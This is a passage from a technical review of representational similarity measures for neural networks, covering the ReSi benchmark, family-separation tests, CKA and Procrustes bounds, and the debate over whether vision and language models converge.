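The mistakes were systematic. OpenAI's CLIP ResNet-50 often ranked first when another network had generated the data. Four of the 20 source networks ranked worse than second on average when they had generated the data themselves.

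Networks with more neurons have more weights to fit, which could give them an unfair advantage. To test this, Avitan and Golan reduced every network to 500 principal components, but recovery did not improve. This result also makes it less likely that the problem came from having too few images. The training trials in each fit used only about 989 different images, fewer than the number of neurons in many of the networks, so even millions of trials might leave parts of $W$ undetermined. With 500 components, there were more images than dimensions.

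Adding ten more networks lowered the recovery rate to about 70%. Recovery was not much better when only the source's type had to match. The selected network had the right architecture type (convolutional or transformer) about 70% of the time and the right kind of training objective about 72 to 74% of the time. A correct network always has the correct type, so these figures suggest that incorrect selections were usually of the wrong type too.

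### Why flexible fits identify the source less well

A flexible fit can make the wrong network look right. Let $\mathcal T_1$ be a set of allowed maps, such as rotations, and $\mathcal T_2$ a larger set that contains it, such as all linear maps. For any candidate $X$ and target $Y$,

$$\min_{M\in\mathcal T_2}\|XM-Y\|_F\;\le\;\min_{M\in\mathcal T_1}\|XM-Y\|_F .$$

A more flexible mapping can only improve a candidate's fit to the training data. The true source often gains the least because it already fits well. In the earlier example of the plain and stretched networks, a linear map predicts either one perfectly from the other, so regression cannot identify which one produced the data.

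On the real human judgements, Avitan and Golan's 20 networks had these accuracies, compared with 33% for guessing:

| Allowed fit | Weights for a layer of $p$ neurons | Average accuracy | Range across networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 43.2% | 36.9–53.7% |
| One weight per neuron | $p$ | 49.4% | 39.9–55.8% |
| Map to 30 dimensions | $30p$ | 55.7% | 51.2–59.4% |
| Full matrix | $p^2$ | 55.5% | 50.7–59.6% |

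The full matrix raised average accuracy by 12 points but halved the gap between the best and worst networks. Avitan and Golan repeated the recovery simulations with different amounts of flexibility and found that greater flexibility improved prediction but lowered recovery.

They traced the recovery failures partly to changes in geometry. Fitting $W$ to human judgements made the networks' representations more alike. Sources whose geometry changed the most were harder to recover, as were those with a high effective dimension after fitting. Fitting changed CLIP ResNet-50 the least and left it with the lowest effective dimension, about 16. EfficientNet B7, which was often not recovered, changed much more and ended with an effective dimension of about 218.

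The high recovery rate without fitting needs careful interpretation because, in those simulations, the source's original representation contains the exact probabilities that generated the choices. No other candidate can predict better on average, so with enough test trials the source must rank first unless another network makes the same predictions. When the data come from a brain, no candidate is an exact copy of the source. Avitan and Golan therefore call recovery necessary but not sufficient for a reliable comparison. They also caution that their results come from a single behavioural task and may not carry over to brain recordings.

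It may be possible to choose a fit that is flexible enough to predict well but strict enough to identify the source. In CCN's *Representational Alignment* (2025), a session at a conference on computational neuroscience, Thobani and colleagues proposed finding the strictest set of maps that still accurately predicts one animal's brain activity from another's in the same brain area, then using only those maps to compare networks with brains. They report that the resulting predictions are accurate and also distinguish between brain areas.

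### Separating architectures and training methods

Instead of looking for one source, an experimenter can ask whether networks made in the same way score as more similar to each other than to other networks. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, did this with 35 vision networks, all trained on the same ImageNet images. They divided them into six families:

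| Family | Networks |
|---|---|
| Supervised convolutional networks | 14 |
| Supervised vision transformers | 4 |
| ConvNeXt, a convolutional design with ideas from transformers | 4 |
| Swin, a transformer design with ideas from convolutional networks | 4 |
| Self-supervised convolutional networks | 4 |
| Self-supervised vision transformers | 5 |

For each measure, they compared similarity scores within families with scores between families. Their main statistic was

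$$d'=\frac{\mu_{\text{within}}-\mu_{\text{between}}}{\sqrt{\tfrac12\left(\sigma^2_{\text{within}}+\sigma^2_{\text{between}}\right)}},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the scores. If the scores are normally distributed, a $d'$ of 1 means that a random within-family pair scores higher than a random between-family pair about 76% of the time. With a $d'$ of 4, this rises to 99.8%.

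The results for the second-to-last layer, averaged over pairs of families, were:

| Measure | $d'$ |
|---|---|
| RSA | 3.95 |
| Linear CKA | 3.91 |
| Soft matching | 3.59 |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | 2.96 |
| Linear predictivity | 2.09 |
| PWCCA | 1.55 |
| SVCCA | 1.02 |

Soft matching pairs individual neurons of one network with those of the other, and can divide a neuron's match among several neurons if the layers have different widths. It allows less freedom than Procrustes, which uses rotations, and Procrustes allows less than linear predictivity. Of the three, soft matching has the highest $d'$ and linear predictivity the lowest. *Measuring the Measures* (2025), a closely related study, reports the same pattern, which agrees with Avitan and Golan's finding that flexible fits obscure differences between networks.

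RSA's lead over CKA is too small to matter. Wu and colleagues used the Pearson version of RSA, so the result may not apply to RSA with Euclidean distance.

### Combining the measures

Wu and colleagues then combined all seven measures with similarity network fusion, a method from genetics. For each measure, they made a table of similarities between the 35 networks and a second table that kept only each network's links to its five nearest neighbours. They then repeatedly updated the tables. Leaving out a small correction for numerical stability, the update for measure $v$ is

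$$P^{(v)}\leftarrow N^{(v)}\left(\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{u\neq v}P^{(u)}\right)N^{(v)\top},$$

where $P^{(v)}$ is the full table, $N^{(v)}$ is the nearest-neighbour table and $m$ is the number of measures. Two networks become more similar if their close neighbours under one measure are similar to each other under the other measures. The average of the final tables is the combined score.

The combined score had a $d'$ of 12.42, about three times that of RSA. A simple average of the seven measures did not give this improvement. However, the update also smooths scores among neighbouring networks, which could increase $d'$ by reducing variation within families, even without new information from other measures. Running the same procedure on several copies of RSA alone could test this. The combined score for two networks depends on which other networks are in the set, so it cannot replace a measure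 that compares a single pair.

Wu and colleagues ran a similar test on brain scans of four people who had viewed the same 1,000 photographs. Ten visual regions served as the families, so a good measure should give higher scores to the same region in two people than to different regions. Geometry-based measures and soft matching again did better than more flexible ones, and the combined score had the highest $d'$, at 21.45. The team left out SVCCA and PWCCA because the scans had so many measurement points relative to images that it inflated these scores.

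### What family membership can test

Each network's family is known with certainty, but family membership does not measure function. Networks from different families may compute the same thing, and a similarity measure that correctly rates them as similar will have a lower $d'$.

Suppose one family contains rotated copies of the plain network and another contains rotated copies of the stretched network, each with its readout adjusted to keep the outputs the same. Linear CKA is 1 within each family and 0.71 between them, so it separates the families perfectly. Mean CCA is 1 for every pair, so it cannot separate them, but it correctly reflects that all the networks give the same output for every input.

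Conversely, networks in the same family can behave differently. McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERT models would all belong to one family, although they handled unfamiliar sentences very differently. A measure that detected those differences would give lower similarity scores within the family and might appear worse at separating families.

The choice of families can also penalize a measure for finding real similarities. In Wu and colleagues' combined scores, self-supervised ResNets were closer to self-supervised transformers than to supervised ResNets. This may reflect a real effect of the training method, but any similarity between the two self-supervised groups lowers $d'$ because they count as different families. The clusters of self-supervised networks also changed when the team used CIFAR-10 images.

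Some of the separation may come from how the team recorded the activations. For convolutional networks, they generally used features averaged over positions in the image, while for ordinary vision transformers, they averaged the representations of image patches. A measure could detect differences between these recording methods that have little to do with what the networks compute.

Linear predictivity and CCA-based measures may therefore score low either because they miss important differences or because the families hold much the same linearly decodable information. Wu and colleagues leave this question open. Klabunde and colleagues caution against expecting functional and representational measures to correlate in general. Bo and colleagues argue that testing measures against behaviour is more informative than testing them against architecture.

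Family separation is still a useful test for a measure meant to detect a network's architecture or training method. To test whether the measure also tracks behaviour, an experimenter can compare pairs of networks from different families that make similar errors with pairs from the same family that make different errors, keeping accuracy matched throughout. If the measure always gives higher similarity to the same-family pairs, it is mainly detecting how the networks were made.

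## Comparing many measures in one benchmark suite

A measure can separate families of networks well and still fail to predict their errors, so one test is a poor basis for choosing between measures. ReSi, which Klabunde and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, runs six tests on 24 measures using the same networks. It covers 14 architectures and seven datasets across the graph, language and image domains.

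### The six tests

The graph networks classify nodes in a graph, such as papers linked by citations. The language models are BERT, ALBERT (a variant of BERT whose layers share their weights) and the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2. The image classifiers are three ResNets, two VGG networks (convolutional networks without skip connections) and two vision transformers. Five of the tests compare only the last hidden layer.

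Two tests take their ground truth from predictions. For each architecture and dataset, the team trained ten networks with different seeds, which gives 45 pairs. One test correlates each pair's similarity score with its accuracy gap, and the other with its disagreement rate and Jensen-Shannon divergence. To avoid the compute needed for pretraining, the team fine-tuned existing language models. The BERT models started from different pretraining seeds, while the ALBERT models all started from one pretrained model and the SmolLM2 models all started from another.

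Three tests use groups of five networks, with each group trained under different conditions. A measure should rate networks in the same group as more similar than networks from different groups. The table lists the groups the team kept after checking the networks' accuracy.

| Test | Graphs | Language | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized labels | 0, 25 or 100% of labels random | 0, 75 or 100% replaced by five meaningless labels (0 or 100% for SmolLM2) | 0, 50 or 75% random |
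| Shortcut features | label added to each node's features, correct for 0, 50 or 100% of nodes | extra token that gives the label, correct at one of three rates up to 100% | coloured dot for each class, correct on 0, 75 or 100% of images |
| Augmentation | 0, 20 or 80% of links removed at each pass through the data | words swapped, deleted, inserted or replaced by synonyms, at two or three rates | three levels of random noise |

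For the shortcut test, the team recorded activations on data with random shortcuts. A network that relies on the coloured dot gets many of these images wrong, so its accuracy shows how much it uses the shortcut.

The last test checks layer order within a single network. For any layers $i\le j<k\le l$, it requires

$$m(R^{(i)},R^{(l)})\le m(R^{(j)},R^{(k)}),$$

where $m$ is the similarity score and $R^{(i)}$ is the representation at layer $i$. Layers 1 and 4, for example, should be no more similar than layers 2 and 3. Skip connections could break this pattern, so the team recorded activations only after complete blocks, where no skip connection bypasses the recording point.

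### Results across domains

Klabunde and colleagues ranked the measures for every combination of test, dataset and architecture, then compared the distributions of ranks. CKA came first in language, eighth in vision and eleventh in graphs. Jaccard similarity, which few researchers use, ranked best in vision, and neighbourhood measures in general did well on graphs. Procrustes distance was always in the top half. The popular measures RSA and SVCCA didn't stand out.

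These ranks don't show how large the differences are. Tied measures all receive the best rank in the tie, and some tests are easy enough that many measures tie. On the shortcut test for ResNet18, 12 of the 24 measures scored 1.00 after rounding.

The 24 measures also include near-duplicates. The orthogonal angular shape metric is the arccosine of the same overlap, $\|X^\top Y\|_*$, that determines the scaled Procrustes distance. The two therefore order every set of pairs identically, and any measure that ranks below one also ranks below the other. GULP is also a near-duplicate, because the team set its penalty $\lambda$ to 0, which makes it a CCA distance, so its results don't cover the larger penalties that worked best on BERT probes.

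The next table gives results for one model and dataset per domain: GraphSAGE on Flickr (a graph of linked photographs), BERT on SST-2 and ResNet18 on 100 ImageNet classes. Each cell lists results in the order graphs, language, images. The rows for accuracy, output and layer order contain Spearman correlations, signed so that higher is better. The other rows contain the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Its chance level is about 0.29, except in BERT's augmentation test, where it is about 0.44 because there are only two groups.

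| Test | PWCCA | CKA | Jaccard | Procrustes, scaled | Procrustes, unscaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | −0.05 / −0.33 / −0.02 | 0.27 / −0.06 / 0.36 | 0.28 / 0.17 / −0.11 | 0.28 / −0.14 / 0.21 | −0.06 / 0.10 / 0.08 |
| Output difference (divergence) | 0.38 / −0.32 / 0.13 | 0.58 / 0.48 / 0.30 | 0.42 / 0.54 / 0.36 | 0.63 / 0.40 / 0.24 | −0.18 / 0.49 / 0.10 |
| Randomized labels | 0.44 / 0.27 / 0.81 | 0.66 / 0.59 / 1.00 | 0.43 / 0.35 / 1.00 | 0.43 / 0.49 / 0.72 | 0.62 / 0.86 / 0.70 |
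| Shortcut features | 0.43 / 0.32 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 0.38 / 1.00 | 0.83 / 0.64 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.43 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.52 / 1.00 |
| Augmentation | 0.57 / 0.35 / 0.90 | 0.75 / 0.61 / 0.90 | 0.88 / 0.39 / 0.79 | 0.76 / 0.52 / 0.71 | 0.81 / 0.43 / 0.58 |
| Layer order | 1.00 / 1.00 / 0.11 | 0.89 / 0.96 / 0.87 | 0.97 / 0.96 / 0.55 | 0.98 / 0.99 / 0.55 | 1.00 / 0.89 / 0.55 |

Correlations with accuracy differences are weak, with a maximum of 0.42 across all 24 measures and three domains. For BERT, 15 of the 24 correlations are negative, so pairs with larger accuracy gaps tended to score as more similar. Ding and colleagues also found low correlations among image networks that differed only in their seed, and the same explanations apply here, including a small and noisy spread in accuracy.

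Most measures tracked differences in outputs better than differences in accuracy. For BERT, the three neighbourhood measures had correlations of 0.49 to 0.56 with output divergence, compared with 0.14 to 0.30 with accuracy differences. This supports using individual predictions as the target when networks have similar accuracy.

### Why PWCCA's results reverse

PWCCA orders the layers of GraphSAGE and BERT perfectly but hardly orders those of ResNet18. On shortcuts, however, its score is nearly perfect for ResNet18 and much closer to chance for the other two.

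The number of inputs probably explains part of this. PWCCA approaches its maximum even for unrelated layers when there are about as many inputs as neurons, and SST-2's validation set has 872 sentences, barely more than BERT's 768 neurons. MNLI has nearly 10,000 validation examples. With the same BERT architecture, PWCCA's AUPRC rises from 0.27 on SST-2 to 0.65 on MNLI for randomized labels, and from 0.32 to 0.56 for shortcuts. ResNet18 has 512 neurons in its last hidden layer, and the team used 5,000 images. But GraphSAGE had 256 neurons and 10,000 nodes, so PWCCA's low shortcut score there needs another explanation.

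In the layer-order test on ResNet18, results can also differ because the measures were computed on different matrices. Before the final averaging step, a convolutional layer has activations at many positions in the image. Klabunde and colleagues reduced these to a 7-by-7 grid and, for most measures, treated every position of every channel as a separate neuron, which gives 25,088 neurons for 512 channels. For measures that need more inputs than neurons, or that take too long on wide layers, they instead treated each position as a separate input and kept only every 49th row. They acknowledge that this solution is not ideal.

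### What scaling does to Procrustes distance

ReSi includes two versions of Procrustes distance that differ only in preprocessing. Both centre the representations, but only one scales them to unit norm. If $d_{\text{scaled}}$ is the distance after scaling, the unscaled distance is

$$d_{\text{unscaled}}^2=\big(\|X\|_F-\|Y\|_F\big)^2+\|X\|_F\,\|Y\|_F\;d_{\text{scaled}}^2 .$$

The first term is the difference in size, and the second is the difference in shape multiplied by the two sizes. Suppose one pair of representations has norms 10 and 12 and a squared scaled distance of 0.10. Its squared unscaled distance is $4+12=16$. Another pair has norms 10 and 10 and a squared scaled distance of 0.15, so its squared unscaled distance is 15. The first pair is closer than the second with scaling but farther apart without it.

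Leaving out scaling raised the AUPRC on randomized labels from 0.49 to 0.86 for BERT and from 0.43 to 0.62 for GraphSAGE, which may be because memorizing random labels changes the overall size of a network's activations. But it also lowered the correlation with output differences for GraphSAGE from 0.63 to −0.18. Activation size probably varied between GraphSAGE networks trained from different seeds for reasons that had little to do with their predictions.

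Therefore, neither version is better in general. Researchers who scale representations assume that their size carries no relevant information. They can test this assumption by running both versions on networks with known differences.

### Limits of the designed groups

Klabunde and colleagues kept groups whose accuracies formed clear clusters and dropped most of those that overlapped. The remaining groups are more likely to differ, but a measure can also separate them more easily by accuracy alone, without detecting the shortcut or the augmentation.

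Some simple statistics did very well. One is concentricity, the average cosine between each input's activations and the mean activation, which gives one number per network. For BERT on SST-2, the difference in concentricity between two networks separated the randomized-label groups with an AUPRC of 0.96, compared with 0.59 for CKA. A measure can therefore score highly on this test without comparing how two networks respond to individual sentences.

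The randomized-label test on graphs can also penalize a measure for being right. Each seed came with its own random labels, so the five networks trained entirely on random labels memorized five different labellings, and there is little reason for them to arrange the nodes in the same way. A measure that rates them as dissimilar may be right, but it scores lower because the test treats them as one group. This could explain why scaled Procrustes distance scored only 0.43 for GraphSAGE on Flickr. The norm of the difference between two networks' unscaled tables of distances, which is sensitive to overall spread, scored 0.92.

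None of the six tests uses networks with a known algorithm, so a high rank in ReSi is not evidence that a measure tracks mechanism. Klabunde and colleagues suggest adding tests based on the input or internal features that networks use, if the methods for finding these features are reliable.

ReSi also tests only classifiers, even among its language models, so the results may not carry over to text generation. Apart from the test of layer order, its tests cover only the last hidden layer, where the team could be most confident that a difference in behaviour reflected a difference in the representation. The team suggests extending the tests to earlier layers by checking that probes on those layers follow the same behavioural pattern as the full network.

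### Agreement with behaviour across vision networks

ReSi's prediction tests compare networks that differ only in their seeds. In *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024) compared networks with much larger differences. Their 19 image networks included convolutional networks and transformers, supervised and self-supervised models, and untrained versions of four architectures. They used 20 datasets, some with distorted images of ImageNet classes and others with new tasks, such as recognizing faces or flowers.

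For each network and dataset, they trained a new linear classifier on the second-to-last layer and recorded its answers on held-out images. They compared these answers with nine behavioural measures, including error consistency and correlations between confusion matrices, which count how often each class is mistaken for each other class. They then correlated the average behavioural similarity of each pair of networks with its representational similarity:

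| Measure | Average correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| Procrustes | 0.70 |
| Linear CKA | 0.66 |
| RSA | 0.53 |
| Linear predictivity | 0.30 |
| CCA | 0.22 |

Procrustes distance, CKA and RSA also separated trained from untrained networks best. Procrustes had an average $d'$ of 3.73, compared with 0.57 for CCA and 0.55 for linear predictivity. Soft matching was best at separating architectures, with a $d'$ of 1.61. The behavioural measures separated trained from untrained networks with a $d'$ of at least 1.68, but reached at most 0.61 for architectures. These results suggest that a measure that emphasizes architecture is picking up differences that have little effect on behaviour.

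Linear predictivity did poorly even though neuroscientists often use it to compare networks with brains. Bo and colleagues attribute this to the flexibility of regression, which can predict an untrained network's activations well from a trained network's, so the score averaged over both directions remains high.

The correlations with behaviour may depend heavily on the contrast between trained and untrained networks. If four of the 19 networks were untrained, 60 of the 171 pairs would contain one network of each kind. A measure that only distinguished trained from untrained networks would give these pairs low similarity, as the behavioural measures do. It could therefore correlate well with behaviour without capturing any differences among trained networks. Repeating the analysis on trained networks alone would show how much of the 0.70 correlation remains.

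ReSi gives a reason to expect a smaller gap between the measures when models differ only in their random seed. On the 100 ImageNet classes, the correlation between similarity and output divergence, averaged over the seven image architectures, was 0.11 for linear regression, 0.08 for scaled Procrustes and 0.07 for CKA, so the large advantage of Procrustes and CKA does not appear there. Bo and colleagues note that they did not fully explore small differences such as initialization.

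They also report that the behavioural measures agreed with each other more than the representational ones did, with average correlations of 0.85 and 0.58. Part of this difference arises because two of the behavioural measures contain the same information by definition. The Hamming distance $H$ is the number of images that only one of two networks gets right, and the agreement score is $1-2H/n$ for $n$ images.

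Because the answers came from newly trained linear classifiers, the results are strong evidence about what information can be decoded from the networks, but weaker evidence about what the networks themselves do. Bo and colleagues add that a different readout, such as one that uses only a few neurons, could change the ranking.

### Measures based on diffusion geometry

Most measures in ReSi compare one layer with another. Khandait and Gerken proposed measures in May 2026 that can combine several layers of each network before comparing them. They begin with the centred table of inner products, $K=XX^\top$, and turn it into a table of probabilities:

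$$P=J+\alpha K,$$

where every entry of $J$ is $1/n$ and $\alpha$ is small enough that no entry of $P$ is negative. Each row of $P$ adds up to 1, so one can treat $P_{ij}$ as the probability of moving from input $i$ to input $j$ in a random walk. The matrix $P^2$ then describes two steps of this walk.

The rows and columns of $K$ add up to 0, so $JK=KJ=0$, and therefore

$$P^2=J+\alpha^2K^2 .$$

CKA removes $J$ by centring and is unaffected by the factor $\alpha^2$. Two-step linear CKA is thus ordinary CKA with $K^2$ in place of $K$. This squares every eigenvalue, which gives even more weight to large principal components. For example, if two networks share two components, and the first component has twice the eigenvalue of the second in both networks, it counts four times as much in the numerator of ordinary CKA and 16 times as much in the two-step version. Khandait and Gerken's final "multi-scale"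 score averages the two versions, with double weight on the ordinary one. This helps explain why the results changed so little. For ResNet18, the score's correlation with accuracy differences was 0.38, compared with 0.36 for ordinary CKA.

They combine layers by multiplying their tables $P$, then compare the products from the two networks. By the same algebra, the result depends on the product of the layers' $K$ matrices, and structure that appears in only one layer tends to disappear. They call the CKA version AD-CKA and the distance correlation version AD-DistCorr. Distance correlation is similar to CKA but starts from distances between inputs instead of inner products.

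These measures had the highest correlations in several of ReSi's settings. For BERT on SST-2, AD-CKA's correlation with accuracy differences was 0.43, while CKA's was −0.06 and the best of the original 24 measures had 0.35. For SmolLM2 on the same dataset, AD-DistCorr's correlation with output divergence was 0.74, compared with 0.57 for ordinary distance correlation. But for BERT's output divergence, AD-CKA's correlation was 0.40, below CKA's 0.48. AD-CKA also improved on the older measures in Ding and colleagues' stress tests.

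As on the stress tests, some of the gain may come from the layers used. Comparing AD-CKA with ordinary CKA averaged over the same layers would separate the effect of layer choice from that of diffusion geometry. For BERT, the team used layers 1, 3, 6, 9 and 12 to predict accuracy differences but only layers 11 and 12 to predict output differences. If they chose these layers by looking at benchmark results, the best scores partly reflect that selection.

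The image results are weaker across all the architectures tested. The main results cover two ResNets and two VGG networks, and the appendix adds another ResNet and both vision transformers. Over all seven, AD-CKA's average correlation with accuracy differences is 0.01, the same as for ordinary CKA. Results on graphs were mixed. A product of many tables becomes nearly uniform and loses its information, so Khandait and Gerken combine at most eight layers.

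### Choosing a measure from a suite

Overall ranks are a poor guide for a specific question. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether fine-tuned language models depend on the same shortcut. ReSi's shortcut test is the closest match, and its full results for three measures are:

| Measure | BERT, MNLI | ALBERT, MNLI | SmolLM2, MNLI | BERT, SST-2 | ALBERT, SST-2 | SmolLM2, SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
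| CKA | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Jaccard | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Procrustes, scaled | 0.60 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.66 |

CKA ranks first in language overall, but Jaccard has a higher average here (0.71 to 0.67) and a higher minimum (0.56 to 0.38), so it is the safer choice for an unfamiliar architecture. Someone working with a model like SmolLM2 on a task like SST-2 might still prefer CKA. With only five networks per group, small differences between measures are not reliable.

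A similarity measure with a good average may still be unreliable if its results vary widely between models. Klabunde and colleagues recommend Jaccard similarity for tracking output differences in vision. Its average correlation with divergence on the 100 ImageNet classes was 0.21, well above CKA's 0.07. However, the correlation ranged from 0.47 for the smaller vision transformer to −0.30 for the larger one.

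Researchers should also use benchmark results computed from activations recorded the same way as their own. ReSi's main BERT results use the activations of a special token at the start of the text, which feed the final classifier. Averaging over all tokens instead raised PWCCA's AUPRC for BERT on MNLI from 0.56 to 0.83 on shortcuts but lowered it from 0.65 to 0.35 on randomized labels.

The code and trained networks are public, so adding a new measure requires only a function that takes two representations and returns a number. The comparisons run on ordinary processors, while a new test usually requires training more networks on graphics cards. To get a fair result:

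1. Choose the measure's settings, including which layers it uses, on some architectures and report its results on others.
2. Give it the same layers and preprocessing as the existing measures, or run those measures again under the new conditions.
3. Include a simple statistic, such as the difference in concentricity, as a baseline.
4. Report every architecture and dataset, along with the chance level of each test.
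5. List the cases in which the measure returns no value.

Missing values matter because they may occur in the hardest cases. In ReSi, PWCCA returned no value for several networks because of numerical errors. Averaging over the remaining networks could make PWCCA look more reliable than it is.

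## When measures rank the same pairs differently

Two measures with similar benchmark results can rank the same pairs of networks differently. One might rate networks A and B as more similar than C and D while the other does the reverse, and both calculations can be correct. A few checks can often reveal the cause, and it makes sense to start with causes unrelated to what the networks learned.

### Finding the cause

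The effect of chance should be checked first, especially in comparisons between networks and brains, which Murphy and colleagues note usually involve many more neurons than inputs. Suppose two wide layers have a CKA of 0.90 with a critical value of 0.89, and two narrow layers have a CKA of 0.60 with a critical value of 0.11. Calibration changes the scores to 0.09 and 0.55, reversing their order. If two measures agree after calibration, their original disagreement came from their baselines.

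Two measures may also rank the same pairs differently because the activations were preprocessed differently. In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) collected about 100 similarity measures from 14 software packages, because names and implementations vary so much that scores from different studies are hard to compare. Computing both measures on the same saved activations, with the same centring, scaling and averaging over tokens or image positions, tests whether preprocessing explains the disagreement.

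If the disagreement remains, the measures may have different invariances. One way to test this is to fit both a rotation and a general linear map from one layer to the other and compare their errors on new inputs. If only the linear map fits well, the layers probably contain the same directions with different variances. CCA and regression will then rate the layers as more similar than CKA, Procrustes and RSA do.

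The measures may also weight large and small principal components differently. Cloos and colleagues check this by taking each component of one layer and measuring how much of its variance a linear map from the other layer can predict. If the map predicts the large components well and the small ones badly, CKA can be high while Procrustes and CCA show a clear difference.

Finally, one measure may depend on the overall arrangement of the inputs and the other on their nearest neighbours. Suppose two networks both divide 1,000 inputs into the same two distant clusters of 500 but arrange the inputs within each cluster in unrelated ways. If the component that separates the clusters has a variance of 100 and nine other components have a variance of 1 each, linear CKA is about 0.999, but the overlap of the ten nearest neighbours is 10/499, or about 0.02. Computing the overlap for several values of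 $k$, the number of neighbours, reveals the cause, because the overlap rises to 1 at $k=499$, where each input's neighbours are all the other inputs in its cluster.

### Which disagreements are possible

Some combinations of scores cannot occur. *Contravariance Theory* proves that if linear CKA is close enough to 1, Procrustes and regression must also find a close match. Let $X$ be the narrower layer, $Y$ the wider one and $c$ their CKA, and let $\tau$ be the factor that gives the inner-product tables of $\tau X$ and $Y$ the same norm. For the best rotation $Q$ of $X$ into the space of $Y$, we can write the result as

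$$\frac{\|\tau XQ-Y\|_F^2}{\|Y\|_F^2}\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2r(1-c)}{\gamma_Y}} .$$

Here $\gamma_Y$ is the effective number of dimensions of $Y$, and $r$ is the rank of the difference between the two tables. This rank is at most the total number of neurons in the two layers. The left side is the share of $Y$ that the rotated layer fails to reproduce. Regression can choose the same map, so its error on these inputs is no larger.

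The guarantee is useful only when CKA is extremely high. For two layers of 768 neurons, $r$ can be as large as 1,536. If $\gamma_Y$ is 20, CKA must be above 0.9999 to guarantee an error below 10%.

This explains an apparent conflict with Cloos and colleagues, who adjusted artificial data to control two scores at once. On one dataset, they found that a high angular Procrustes score implied a high CKA, but not the reverse. The angular Procrustes score is the angle between the two layers after the best rotation, rescaled so that 1 is a perfect match. Suppose $Y$ has one component with a singular value of 10 and 100 components with a singular value of 1, and $X$ has only the large component. CKA is 0.995, but half the variance of $Y$ is missing from $X$ and the angular Procrustes score is 0.5. The theorem allows this because its limit on the error is also about 0.50.

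The proof also applies only to linear CKA, since a CKA of 1 with a nonlinear kernel doesn't guarantee that a linear map relates the layers. It covers only the inputs used to compute the score, and it assumes the regression fits those inputs as well as possible. Penalizing large weights or testing on new inputs can therefore lower the regression score.

There is no such guarantee in the other direction. Suppose two networks compute the same function from two uncorrelated features of equal variance. The first has $M$ copies of one feature and a single copy of the other, the second has the reverse, and each divides its outgoing weights among the copies. A linear map predicts either layer perfectly from the other, but

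$$\text{CKA}=\frac{2M}{M^2+1},$$

which is 0.20 for $M=10$ and 0.02 for $M=100$. A low CKA is therefore weak evidence that two layers contain different features.

### Do vision and language models converge?

The clearest large-scale disagreement concerns the claim that vision and language models become more alike as they become more capable. Gröger and colleagues re-examined it with 1,024 pairs of images and texts. They gave the images to 17 vision models and the texts to 12 language models, which makes 204 pairs of models. For each pair they reported the highest score over all pairs of layers, as earlier work had done. They then correlated the scores with the language models' capability, before and after calibration by permutation:

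| Measure | Raw scores | Calibrated scores |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |
| CKNNA, a version of CKA restricted to nearest neighbours | about 0.87 | about 0.87 |

The raw scores all rose with capability, and the measures showed different trends only after calibration. More capable models tend to be wider and deeper, and the widest layers had eight times as many neurons as there were inputs. Chance alone could therefore produce much of the raw trend in CKA and Procrustes. Calibration hardly changed neighbour overlap because its baseline is low at any width.

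Gröger and colleagues concluded that the models converge on which inputs are neighbours but found little evidence that they converge on overall geometry. They also found no alignment in the distances between nearby inputs after calibration, using a version of CKA that responds only to short distances. The results do not rule out a weaker global trend, because a correlation of 0.45 is still positive and the 204 pairs involve only 12 language models.

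*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison changes two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores the size of distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. To separate the two differences, the researchers needed a global measure that ignores the size of distances.

They used the minimum spanning tree, which connects all $n$ inputs with $n-1$ links whose total length is as small as possible. If $T_X$ and $T_Y$ are the sets of links for the two representations, the score is

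$$S(X,Y)=\frac{|T_X\cap T_Y|}{n-1}.$$

Its expected value by chance is $2/n$, or about 0.002 for 1,024 inputs. With the same calibration method, all of the same 204 pairs scored significantly above chance. Scores generally rose with capability and had a Spearman correlation of 0.968 with neighbour overlap.

You and colleagues then required the distances to match as well. They divided each representation's distances by their 90th percentile to get $\tilde D_X$ and $\tilde D_Y$, and gave each shared neighbour or tree link the weight

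$$w_{ij}=\left(\frac{\min\{\tilde D_X(i,j),\,\tilde D_Y(i,j)\}}{\max\{\tilde D_X(i,j),\,\tilde D_Y(i,j)\}}\right)^{1/t},$$

where a smaller $t$ is stricter. If one distance is 10% longer than the other, the weight is 0.91 for $t=1$ and 0.39 for $t=0.1$. At $t=0.1$, the calibrated scores fell to 39% of their original level for neighbours and 35% for tree links. At $t=0.01$, both fell to about 6%. A stricter requirement has to lower the scores, so the more informative result is that their rise with capability also flattened at both scales.

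The two papers agree that more capable models increasingly share neighbours, and that there is much less evidence that their distances converge. They disagree about whether the convergence is only local. The spanning tree is weaker evidence on this point than its high correlation with neighbour overlap suggests. If no two distances are equal, the tree links each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of it. Recomputing the overlap between trees without these links would test more directly whether the models agree on global structure.

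### Which networks look most like the brain

The choice of measure also affects which networks appear most similar to the brain. Soni and colleagues compared many networks with brain data in 2024. *Contravariance Theory* reports that, across those networks, scores from ridge regression and RSA correlated at 0.73, those from ridge regression and CKA at 0.67, and those from RSA and CKA at 0.64. If the scores are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.64 means that RSA and CKA rank about 28% of network pairs in opposite orders.

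Cloos and colleagues found similar disagreements when they compared recurrent networks with recordings from two brain areas in monkeys. The measures ranked the networks differently, and whether most networks scored above baselines made from altered versions of the recordings depended on the measure. *How aligned are different alignment metrics?* (2024) reports that, across vision models, scores for similarity to brain activity had low, sometimes negative, correlations with scores for similarity to human behaviour.

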